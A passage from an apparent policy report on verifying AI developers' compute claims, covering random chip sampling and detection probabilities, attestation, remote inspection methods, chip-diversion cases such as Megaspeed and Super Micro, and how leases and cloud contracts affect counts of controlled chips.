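The inspector then draws the sample with a random number generator, as late as possible and preferably after arriving. A developer that knew the selection a week ahead would only need to have those chips in place. If the staff suggest convenient racks, the inspector can look at them, but the probabilities below won't apply to them.

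The inspector then checks the guides' identities against the names sent in advance and uses the rack map to go to each chip's listed position. If the developer has several sites, it should stop moving hardware between them until the inspector has finished, or the same chips might be counted twice.

At each position, the inspector reads the identifier. The server has a label on the outside, but its eight H100s sit under large heat sinks, so reading a number printed on one means shutting the server down and taking it apart. Inspectors will therefore usually read the server's label by eye and the chips' numbers electronically.

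The inspector should also test that the hardware works, for example by giving the chip a calculation with a known answer and timing it. Multiplying two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 needs at least 9 milliseconds for that at its 16-bit peak, so 10 to 15 milliseconds is believable, while the older A100 would need at least 28 milliseconds.

Finally, the inspector records whether each sampled chip was present and working, present but broken, in a different slot, replaced, or not found. A replaced chip is fine if there is a repair ticket from before the inspection. The inspector should record a chip behind a locked door as inaccessible and not check its neighbour instead, because a sample that leaves out inaccessible chips is no longer random. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with the time and location embedded, along with screenshots of the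 matching inventory records.

The inspector can run the completeness test on the same visit by picking some racks from the floor plan, reading the serial number of every chip in them and looking each number up in the asset register. At a small site like the one in Texas, with 1,000 chips in 125 servers, it is simpler to read all the serial numbers and run both tests on the whole stock.

A count only covers the day of the visit, and the training run may have ended months earlier. The inspector has to work back from the count, using the register's additions and disposals, to estimate how many chips were on site during the run. Any errors in the register's dates carry over into that estimate.

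### How many chips to check

Suppose the list has N chips, M of them are missing, and the inspector checks n at random. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − C(N−M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain no missing chips. When the sample is a small part of the list, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

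1 − (1−f)^n

where f is the missing share, M/N. Each draw has a probability of 1−f of landing on a chip that is present, and the inspector misses the problem only if that happens n times in a row.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs to sample 299 chips if 1% of those listed are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are. For long lists the length hardly matters, so at 1% missing a sample of 299 is enough for 50,000 chips or five million. For short lists the exact formula gives a smaller sample. If 10 chips out of 1,000 are missing, for example, the inspector needs to sample 258.

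Someone checking a compute claim can ignore small losses and look for enough missing chips to do a large undisclosed training run. An accountant might care about 0.1% of a fleet, because half a million chips are worth many billions of dollars. About 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation reach 10^26 FLOP. If a developer lists 500,000 chips and 32,500 are absent, the missing fraction f is 6.5%. A random sample of 45 then has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 45 are present is 0.935^45, or 4.9%.

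| Chips missing out of 500,000 | What they could do at 40% utilisation | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32,500 | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 45 |
| 8,000 | 10^26 FLOP in a year | 186 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 299 |
| 3,250 | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 460 |
| 500 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 2,995 |

The required sample is larger if the developer is willing to train slowly on fewer chips, but it is still manageable. It is smaller for smaller fleets, because the same run uses a larger share of their chips. If 32,500 of 50,000 listed chips were missing, three random checks would be enough.

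An inspector who finds one chip missing from a sample of 45 can't tell how many are missing in total, because the result is compatible with anything from about 280 to 59,000 missing chips out of 500,000. The chip may also be absent for an innocent reason. If 1% of the listed chips are away for repair at any time, a sample of 45 has a 36% chance of including at least one of them.

A sample of 300 distinguishes the two situations much better. The inspector should find about three chips missing if only the 1% in repair are absent, and about 22 if another 32,500 are gone. An inspector who investigated further only when nine or more were missing would rarely trouble the honest developer or clear the dishonest one.

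### Why whole racks make a weaker sample

Checking every chip in a few racks saves time, but it is likely to miss hardware that was removed a rack at a time. Suppose each rack holds four servers, or 32 H100s, so that two racks contain 64 chips, which is more than 45. If the missing chips were scattered evenly through the fleet, checking two racks would find at least one missing nearly 99% of the time. But a developer that moves hardware will probably move complete racks, leaving each rack either full or empty. The chance that at least one of two random racks is empty is only 13%.

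To get back to 95%, the inspector has to visit 45 racks, because the n in the formula is now the number of racks. Drawing 45 individual chips from the whole list has the same effect, since a fleet of 500,000 fills more than 15,000 racks and the chips will almost always be in different ones. Reading the other 31 chips in each rack takes little extra work and may catch scattered absences, but the inspector shouldn't report the result as a sample of 1,440 chips.

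Sampling by site is weaker still. Suppose the 500,000 chips are spread equally over 20 sites, and the developer has removed all the chips from one site and 7,500 from a second. An inspector who visits five random sites has a 45% chance of visiting at least one of those two. A random sample of 45 chips from the whole list would typically send inspectors to about 18 of the 20 sites, so most of the cost of a good sample is likely to be travel.

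Even a complete count at all 20 declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one. Chips there are on no list, so the existence test can't select them, and the completeness test covers only the floors the inspector walks. Avellar and Grunewald give a precedent from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to rely heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country.

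### Shavit's inspection scheme

The most detailed proposal for sampling chips is Shavit's from 2023. An inspector would ask for randomly selected chips and check their serial numbers, to confirm that the owner still has them and hasn't secretly resold them. The inspector would also read each chip's log, which holds fingerprints of the model snapshots that its firmware saved, compare these with the training records the developer has reported, and look for physical signs that someone has tampered with the logging. The inspector could do all this at the data centre, or the developer could send the chips to a neutral site if it didn't want inspectors inside.

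The required number of chips per monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−r·Tm)))] × Tm / T

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the developer owns. r is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and Tm is the length of the monitoring period.

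This is the simpler detection formula above, solved for the sample size. H/aT is the number of chips the run needs at full speed, and dividing by C gives their share of the fleet. The term with e is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period, which is 95% if chips save one snapshot every ten days and the period is 30 days. Multiplying by Tm/T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

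Shavit calculates how many chips must be inspected for a 90% chance of catching a training run spread over a year. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP requires 60 inspections a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips, or about 6,000 in a fleet of ten million. A run of just under 10^25 FLOP requires 771 and 77,200, respectively. By the same equation, catching a run of 10^26 FLOP in a fleet of 500,000 takes about 380 inspections a year. That is many more than 45 because Shavit assumes that every chip runs at its full rate all year, so about 3,200 chips could do the whole run.

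Making the run even longer would not help the developer much. The run could use fewer chips, but inspectors would have more chances to find each one.

The guarantee only covers runs of at least twice the size H. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. A regulator that wanted to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore set H to half that and inspect about twice as many chips. Several companies could also pool their hardware so that each contributed only a small share of its fleet. Shavit proposes treating all of their chips as one fleet, but this takes so many inspections that it probably only works for the largest runs.

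Staffing the inspections looks feasible. Shavit considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a rule on training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. Enforcing the rule would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, enforcement would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

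A checker who is only testing a hardware list needs just the serial-number match and can skip the other two steps.

### Printed numbers and electronic identity

A printed serial number is easy to check but also fairly easy to fake, since an inspector sees only the label on the hardware. Reading the number electronically is faster, because a server's management software can list the serial numbers of all eight chips in seconds. But that software runs on the developer's machine, so the developer could alter its output.

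Attestation is a stronger check. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and can confirm which key belongs to which serial number. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers and confirming with attestation, because attestation takes more time and resources. With a sample of only 45, the inspector could reasonably attest every chip in it.

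The chip has to be switched on to answer, so attestation can't check hardware that is still in boxes. A valid signature could also come over the network from a chip in another building instead of the one in front of the inspector. Disconnecting the server from the network before sending the random number prevents this. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access and enough skill can defeat a chip's security features, though most such attacks leave damage that a close inspection should find.

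Attestation also requires a manufacturer that is independent of the developer. Nvidia can vouch for chips it sold to another company, although it has a commercial interest in its customers' good standing. Google designs its own TPUs, so its confirmation is much weaker evidence when Google is the developer making the claim.

Attestation doesn't require anyone to open a server, so a developer could have all 500,000 chips on the list sign on the same day, and inspectors could visit a sample to confirm the locations. A chip's response time also gives some information about its location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server in one millisecond is normally within 100 kilometres of it.

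Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as high. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They acknowledge that a capable adversary could manipulate the delays. Even without manipulation, the method is better at distinguishing Malaysia from China than two data centres on the edge of the same city.

Nvidia has started to offer something similar. Its chief executive told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help verify chips' identity and location, but that some customers and countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast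 Asia*).

### Checking without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald compare on-site inspection with three cheaper ways to look for the same chips.

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
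| Random return requests | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips would find the method hard to evade. A "medium" rating means a sophisticated actor could evade it. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on trials.

Video scores lower mainly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre. The auditor would make this harder by controlling the encrypted connection and giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. For the 45-chip sample, a directed video walkthrough might be a sensible first step, and the auditor would then visit any site where something looks wrong.

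In a random return request, the authorities name a chip by its serial number and the owner must send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the disruption should be small. The authorities would need a registry of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

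The high rating applies to export controls, where the aim is to find out which country a chip is in. Return requests are less useful for checking compute claims. They would expose a register padded with chips that don't exist, since the developer would have nothing to send. But a developer running 32,500 listed chips at a secret site in the same country could take the requested chip from there and send it.

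### Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows what can go wrong with a chip count. Its data centres allegedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwells. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the company's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator, which cites a Bloomberg investigation.

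Some of the hardware may not have been installed. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

Nvidia has consistently said that it found no diversion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips were in them. Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two said they weren't holding anything for Megaspeed. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy.

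At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive repeated that the company's teams had found no evidence of diversion in Malaysia. He also said its lawyer had halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

Megaspeed denies any involvement in sending chips to China. *Megaspeed ดึงทีมกฎหมายสหรัฐฯ ตรวจสต็อกชิป Nvidia ยันโปร่งใสไร้เอี่ยวจีน* (PostToday, 2026) reports that the company has hired a US law firm to count its Nvidia chips and show that it complied with export rules. Because Megaspeed is paying the firm, the count would be more convincing if the firm let someone else draw the sample.

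The US government hasn't published its own count. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) say that American agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check in June 2025 and interviewed the chief executive. The statement doesn't give the result, and the criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues. A Justice Department official told Newsweek (Mollman and Feldman) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia.

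A fairly small sample could have largely settled the matter. Even if only 20,000 of the 136,000 chips had been missing, 19 serial numbers drawn at random from a complete list would have had a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors would have needed that list, a location for every chip, and permission to open any box. If Megaspeed had refused to open a box containing a sampled chip, the inspectors should have recorded an exception.

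It isn't clear that anyone had a complete list of Megaspeed's chips. Stanciuc also reports Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. A sample drawn from a list that left out those chips could not have shown whether they were missing. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to the company. An inspector using a list made at the time of the ban would not have known to look for them.

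### The Super Micro indictment

An inspector on site can also see what looks like the right number of servers and still get the wrong count. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server builder Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown substitutes for servers that had already left.

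A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

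Avellar and Grunewald discuss the case and still rate on-site inspections as highly effective. That rating seems fair for a visit in which the inspector confirms who the guides are, examines the labels and runs a workload on the hardware, but too generous for one in which the inspector only walks past the racks and counts.

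## Chips held through leases, affiliates and cloud contracts

Even a complete count of the chips Anthropic owns would miss almost all the chips it uses. The evidence is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. If the company had spent all of that on Nvidia GB200s at $36,000 each, it would have bought about 13,400.

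Over the same six months, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives the same total. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the prices Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's customers, $8.9 billion would rent between 680,000 and 1.02 million chips continuously for the six months. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which rent at other prices. But the chips it could have bought in that half-year come to only 1% or 2% of those it could have rented.

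SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, rents many of its chips to Anthropic, so a count of its hardware would overstate the compute it could have used for training.

The checker needs to know the developer's controlled capacity, which is the chips it owns, plus those it rents from others, minus those it rents out. A chip counts toward this total on a given day if the developer decided what it worked on that day.

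Rented capacity can grow much faster than owned capacity, so the dates matter even more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion of the half-year bill for the first. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter, based on the amended filing. A checker who spread the half-year bill evenly would overestimate the number of chips in January and underestimate it in June.

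### The Broadcom lease

Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and also leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts attached to the prospectus. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease, and Broadcom has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later with interest, for up to $42 billion of those fees. The five-year rent is $125.2 billion, so the notes could cover about a third of it, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

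A checker could easily miss these chips. The tenant is a subsidiary, so a search for contracts in the parent company's name might not find the lease. The prospectus lists subsidiaries, but US rules let companies leave out minor ones, so an internal chart of the whole group is safer. Bank records could also omit up to a third of the rent, because Anthropic can't draw the notes in cash. The checker should match chips to the lease invoices, however Anthropic paid them.

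Anthropic blacked out the price per pod, the unit in which it leases the chips, so outsiders can only estimate the size of the lease. An auditor with the full contract could find the number of pods by dividing the quarterly fee by that price. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, notes that Broadcom mentioned 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic in an April filing. Dividing $125.2 billion by 3.5 gives about $36 billion per gigawatt. An earlier deal raised a similar amount, about $35 billion, for slightly more than one gigawatt of TPUs, so the lease probably covers all 3.5 gigawatts.

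The number of chips implied by a gigawatt depends on whether the figure covers the whole data centre or only its chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, one gigawatt means about 500,000 chips when it describes the whole site and a million when it describes the chips alone.

On the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as part of the capacity agreement Broadcom had already announced. At $36 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion pays for about half of the 3.5 gigawatts. Adding the $63 billion to the $125.2 billion would therefore probably count half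 of the chips twice. Deliveries start in 2027, so none of the chips could have trained a model in 2026.

### When a cloud contract counts as a lease

The American accounting standard ASC 842 and the international standard IFRS 16 define a lease in nearly the same way. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and decides how and for what purpose to use it.

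Most disputes about cloud contracts concern the word "identified". An asset isn't identified if the supplier can swap it for another throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so, but a right to swap it only for repairs doesn't disqualify it. A share of a larger pool isn't identified unless the customer takes substantially all of the pool's capacity.

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for three years at $2 an hour. The contract is a lease if it names 125 servers in a particular room, only the developer decides what runs on them, and the provider can replace them only if they break. It is a service if the provider promises 1,000 H100s somewhere in its Virginia data centres and can move the developer's work between servers whenever that suits the provider. The developer pays $17.5 million a year for the same amount of compute in both cases, but only the lease puts the chips on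 its balance sheet.

US rules divide leases into finance leases and operating leases. A lease is a finance lease if it is close to a purchase, for example because it covers most of the equipment's remaining life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A five-year lease of new chips with a six-year life covers 83% and would be a finance lease, while a three-year lease covers half and would normally be an operating lease. IFRS 16 doesn't make this distinction for the customer and treats nearly all leases like finance leases. Under both standards, a company can keep leases of 12 months or less off its balance sheet.

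The table shows where the usual arrangements leave a trace.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the list of chips | Trace in the developer's accounts | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Lessor, and often the developer | Right-of-use asset, amortisation and interest; some companies include it in capex | Lease schedule with serial numbers |
| Operating lease | Lessor | Right-of-use asset and a single lease cost, outside capex | Lease schedule and acceptance certificates |
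| Service contract without an identified asset | Cloud company | An expense, and perhaps a note on minimum purchases | Monthly bills and reservation records |
| Special-purpose company | The company itself | The equipment and debt if the developer consolidates it, otherwise only the lease | Its asset list and loan drawdowns |
| Joint venture | The venture | Usually one line for the investment, plus any lease | The agreement on who may use the capacity |
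| Unconsolidated affiliate | The affiliate | An investment line or a note on related parties | Contracts between the two companies |

A company records a right-of-use asset as an amount of money, initially roughly equal to the present value of the future rent. That amount can cover a building as well as chips, so the checker still needs the lease schedule.

The type of lease also affects reported compute expense. The full cost of an operating lease goes into operating expenses, while part of the cost of a finance lease goes into interest. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic expects more of its investment to be capital expenditure and lease obligations, so its compute expense may become a worse guide to its chips than it was in early 2026.

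### Special-purpose companies

The earlier TPU deal uses a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that this company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys racks with more than one gigawatt of TPU capacity, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the debt, and Broadcom covers part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up the company.

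Racks owned by a special-purpose company may still belong in the developer's accounts. Under ASC 810, the American standard on consolidation, a party must consolidate such a company if it directs the company's most important activities and also bears its losses or receives its benefits. If Anthropic leased racks from the company and met both conditions, it would have to add the racks and the debt to its own balance sheet, and the lease would disappear from the group's accounts. Otherwise, Anthropic's accounts would show only the lease. A checker therefore needs to find out first whether the developer consolidates the company, because adding the lease contract to a consolidated asset list that already includes the racks would count them twice.

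The loan agreement can help establish when the racks arrived. Epoch AI expects lenders to release the $34.5 billion of debt in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Each stage would average about $2.2 billion, or 6% of the racks. The lenders' drawdown notices, if the checker can see them, should closely match the delivery notes, because lenders want the racks to exist before they pay for them. Counting all the racks from the announcement in June 2026 would include capacity that was still arriving a year later. Latham & Watkins, which advised Apollo, describes the timetable more loosely, as a multi-year schedule (*Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026)).

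Five separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They lease the buildings to the data-centre operator Fluidstack, which leases them to Anthropic. Epoch AI says these sites house the TPU systems. Adding the one gigawatt of racks to the 1.43 gigawatts of buildings would therefore count much of the same computing twice, once for the company that owns the racks and again for the companies that own the buildings.

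A search of securities filings for Anthropic's name would miss both Broadcom's $29 billion exposure figure and a deal with CoreWeave. Broadcom's quarterly report for June gives that figure as its maximum exposure but, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, calls Anthropic only "a customer". Broadcom's April filing on the compute deal does name Anthropic. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors also mention the CoreWeave deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, which appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings.

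Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have outside co-owners, but they may not co-own the chips. If the joint venture owns only the land, building and power equipment, Meta's chips should still be on Meta's own register, and the checker should count all of them as Meta's. If the venture owns the chips too, they will be on the venture's register, and Meta controls whatever share it has the right to use, regardless of its ownership stake. For example, a company with a 20% stake and a lease on the whole site controls all of the chips there.

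### Adding and subtracting

The following procedure works for any mixture of these arrangements.

1. List every company in the developer's group, every affiliate and joint venture, and every supplier that received money, notes or shares for computing.
2. For each contract, find the chip models, the quantity, the site and who may use the chips.
3. Add the chips rented in and subtract those rented out, from the day the customer could use them until the day it gave them back.
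4. Give each chip to only one user at a time. If several companies report the same chip, follow the contracts to the last company in the chain.
5. Compare the result with the bills on both sides.

Rental chains are common. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and in July 2026 it was in talks to lease data-centre capacity to Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). In principle, three companies could each list the same chip as part of their capacity. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, which avoids this problem in a world total but would leave Anthropic with almost no chips.

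Checking SpaceX's two Colossus sites in the Memphis area requires nearly every step. SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model at Colossus II and in May 2026 agreed to rent part of its capacity to Anthropic, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. A revised prospectus, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, puts the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites. TensorFeed, a weaker source, reports that Anthropic takes the full output of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. That would leave about 105,000 at Colossus II.

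Outside investors own some of the hardware. SpaceWar describes a lease under which SpaceX will pay about $20.2 billion to Valor, an investment firm run by a SpaceX director. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* cites a report linking part of SpaceX's debt to a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor for AI equipment. If SpaceX's balance sheet already includes Valor's chips because the lease is treated as borrowing, the checker shouldn't count them again from the lease. SpaceX also has a compute contract with Google, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*.

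The table shows the calculation for SpaceX. Only the 325,000 figure is reported, and the others are made up to show the method.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| SpaceX owns | 450,000 |
| Leased from Valor | +250,000 |
| Rented to Anthropic | −325,000 |
| Rented to Google | −100,000 |
| SpaceX controls | 275,000 |

A checker who counted only the chips SpaceX owns would get 450,000, which is 64% too many. If SpaceX's balance sheet already included Valor's chips and the checker added them again, the total would be 525,000, almost double the right answer. An inspector could avoid the ownership question by counting the 700,000 chips on the floor and subtracting the two tenants' shares.

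To set an upper bound on SpaceX's training compute, the checker should subtract only the chips that contracts reserve for somebody else. A tenant's chips still count toward the bound if SpaceX may use them whenever they are idle.

The ramp in May and June also makes a large difference. If the 325,000 chips became available evenly over those 61 days, Anthropic had 9.9 million chip-days. Counting all the chips from 1 May would double that. Even if every chip was only as fast as an H100, the extra chip-days would be enough for 8.4 × 10^26 operations at full 16-bit speed, more than eight times California's threshold. SpaceX's records of when it stopped using the chips should match Anthropic's records of when it started, apart from a gap for testing.

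The figure of 325,000 also goes out of date. The May agreement is worth about $45 billion over three years, but Forlini reports that Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. By late 2026, Anthropic probably had rights to many more than 325,000 of SpaceX's chips, though some may not have been ready yet.

SpaceX calls the May contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", but the name doesn't determine whether they are leases. If Anthropic takes all of Colossus 1, that site looks like an identified asset. The chips at Colossus II might not be identified assets if SpaceX can move Anthropic's work to other halls there for its own benefit.

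Either company can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Under ASC 842, a lease lasts only as long as it is enforceable, which may be just the notice period if both sides can leave without a significant penalty. Anthropic could then treat the deal as a short-term lease and keep it off its balance sheet, even though it might pay SpaceX $45 billion. In that case, a checker who looked only at right-of-use assets would miss the 325,000 chips.

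### Capacity rented abroad

Controlled capacity includes rented chips in any country. Suppose a Chinese developer has 5,000 H100s at home and rents 20,000 more in Malaysia. In 90 days, the chips in China could do at most 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision. If the developer claimed 10^26, a checker who looked only at Chinese inventories would reject the claim. All 25,000 chips could do up to 1.9 × 10^26, so the claim is possible.

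Chips that a developer rents abroad don't appear in its country's import records, because they never enter the country. Epoch AI's estimates for China also exclude compute rented from foreign clouds. The checker therefore needs the rental contracts, including those signed by the developer's foreign affiliates.

US export controls used to focus on where chips went and who bought them, but the November 2026 rule also covers remote use. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unlike a customs entry, a licence application could therefore give officials a record of an overseas data centre's tenants.

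The rule doesn't help much with claims about earlier models, since a developer that rented chips abroad in the summer of 2026 may have left no such record. It also gives some tenants a new reason to hide behind intermediaries. A contract with a newly formed company in Singapore may be ordinary, but the checker should find out who controls the company, who pays it and whose staff log in to the chips.

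### Why a commitment is not a chip count

By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. At $45,000 per chip, that would be about seven million chips. These leases had supplied no chips by that date, because a lease starts, for accounting purposes, when the lessor makes the asset available. They start between 2026 and 2028.

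The money will also pay for much more than chips. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases dedicated data centres first and chooses the chips later. Some of its power and data-centre arrangements last 20 years, while its chip leases with Broadcom last five.

The published totals vary widely because they measure different things, and none is an estimate of the chips in use. Global Data Center Hub gives $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments at the end of June, and warns that this figure and the $321.4 billion overlap. Forlini's total is $542 billion to $567 billion, which includes $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. The largest total comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the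 filing counts about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, including agreements signed after September.

Capacity announcements are an even less reliable guide to the chips a developer holds. According to Broadcom (2026), the financing platform it designed with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for several AI developers through 2028, but the first transaction covered just over one gigawatt.

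### Estimating chips from rent

Rent already paid is better evidence than a commitment to pay, because it usually covers chips the developer could use at the time. To get an upper bound on the average number of chips rented, the checker divides the bill by the lowest plausible price per chip-hour and by the number of hours in the period.

The SpaceX contract allows a rare test of this because both the fee and the number of chips are known. A fee of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs works out at $5.27 per GPU-hour, including processors, storage and networking. A checker who knew only the fee and assumed $2 to $3 per GPU-hour would have estimated 570,000 to 860,000 chips. These estimates are correct as upper bounds, but they are 1.8 to 2.6 times the real number.

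Anthropic may have paid a premium to get the chips quickly. Its amended prospectus attributes part of its third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year deals. The SpaceX agreements have a 90-day notice period, and three months at the full fee comes to $3.75 billion, so they could make up most of that sum. This is a guess. Dina cites a TechCrunch article that links the weaker margins to smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale.

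Knowing the terms of even one contract can substantially lower the upper bound on the number of chips a company rents. At $2 an hour per chip, Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion would cover the rent on at most 2.24 million H100s. If $3.75 billion of it went to SpaceX for 325,000 chips, the remaining $6.15 billion would cover at most 1.39 million more, and the bound on the total falls to about 1.72 million. Each further contract the checker reads lowers it again. TPUs and Trainium chips may rent for less than $2 an hour, so these bounds apply only to a fleet of Nvidia hardware.

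As with purchases, newer chips can do more for the same money. At full 16-bit speed, an H100 at $2 an hour does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, while a GB200 at $3 does 3.0 × 10^18. A checker who doesn't know which chips a developer rented should use the GB200 figure, or a higher one if a better deal was available.

This calculation can settle claims by small developers. If a start-up owned no chips and spent $500,000 on cloud computing in a year, it could have bought at most 1.5 × 10^24 operations at 16-bit precision, or 3 × 10^24 at 8-bit. Even if computing had cost half as much, the start-up would have stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25.

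A start-up's cash spending can understate the compute it received, because cloud companies often give young companies free credits and some accept shares as payment. A start-up that spent $500,000 in cash and $5 million in credits could have used 11 times as much compute as the cash alone would buy. The checker should therefore ask the cloud company for the chip-hours it supplied as well as the amount it charged.

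## Finding hardware that is missing from the developer's list

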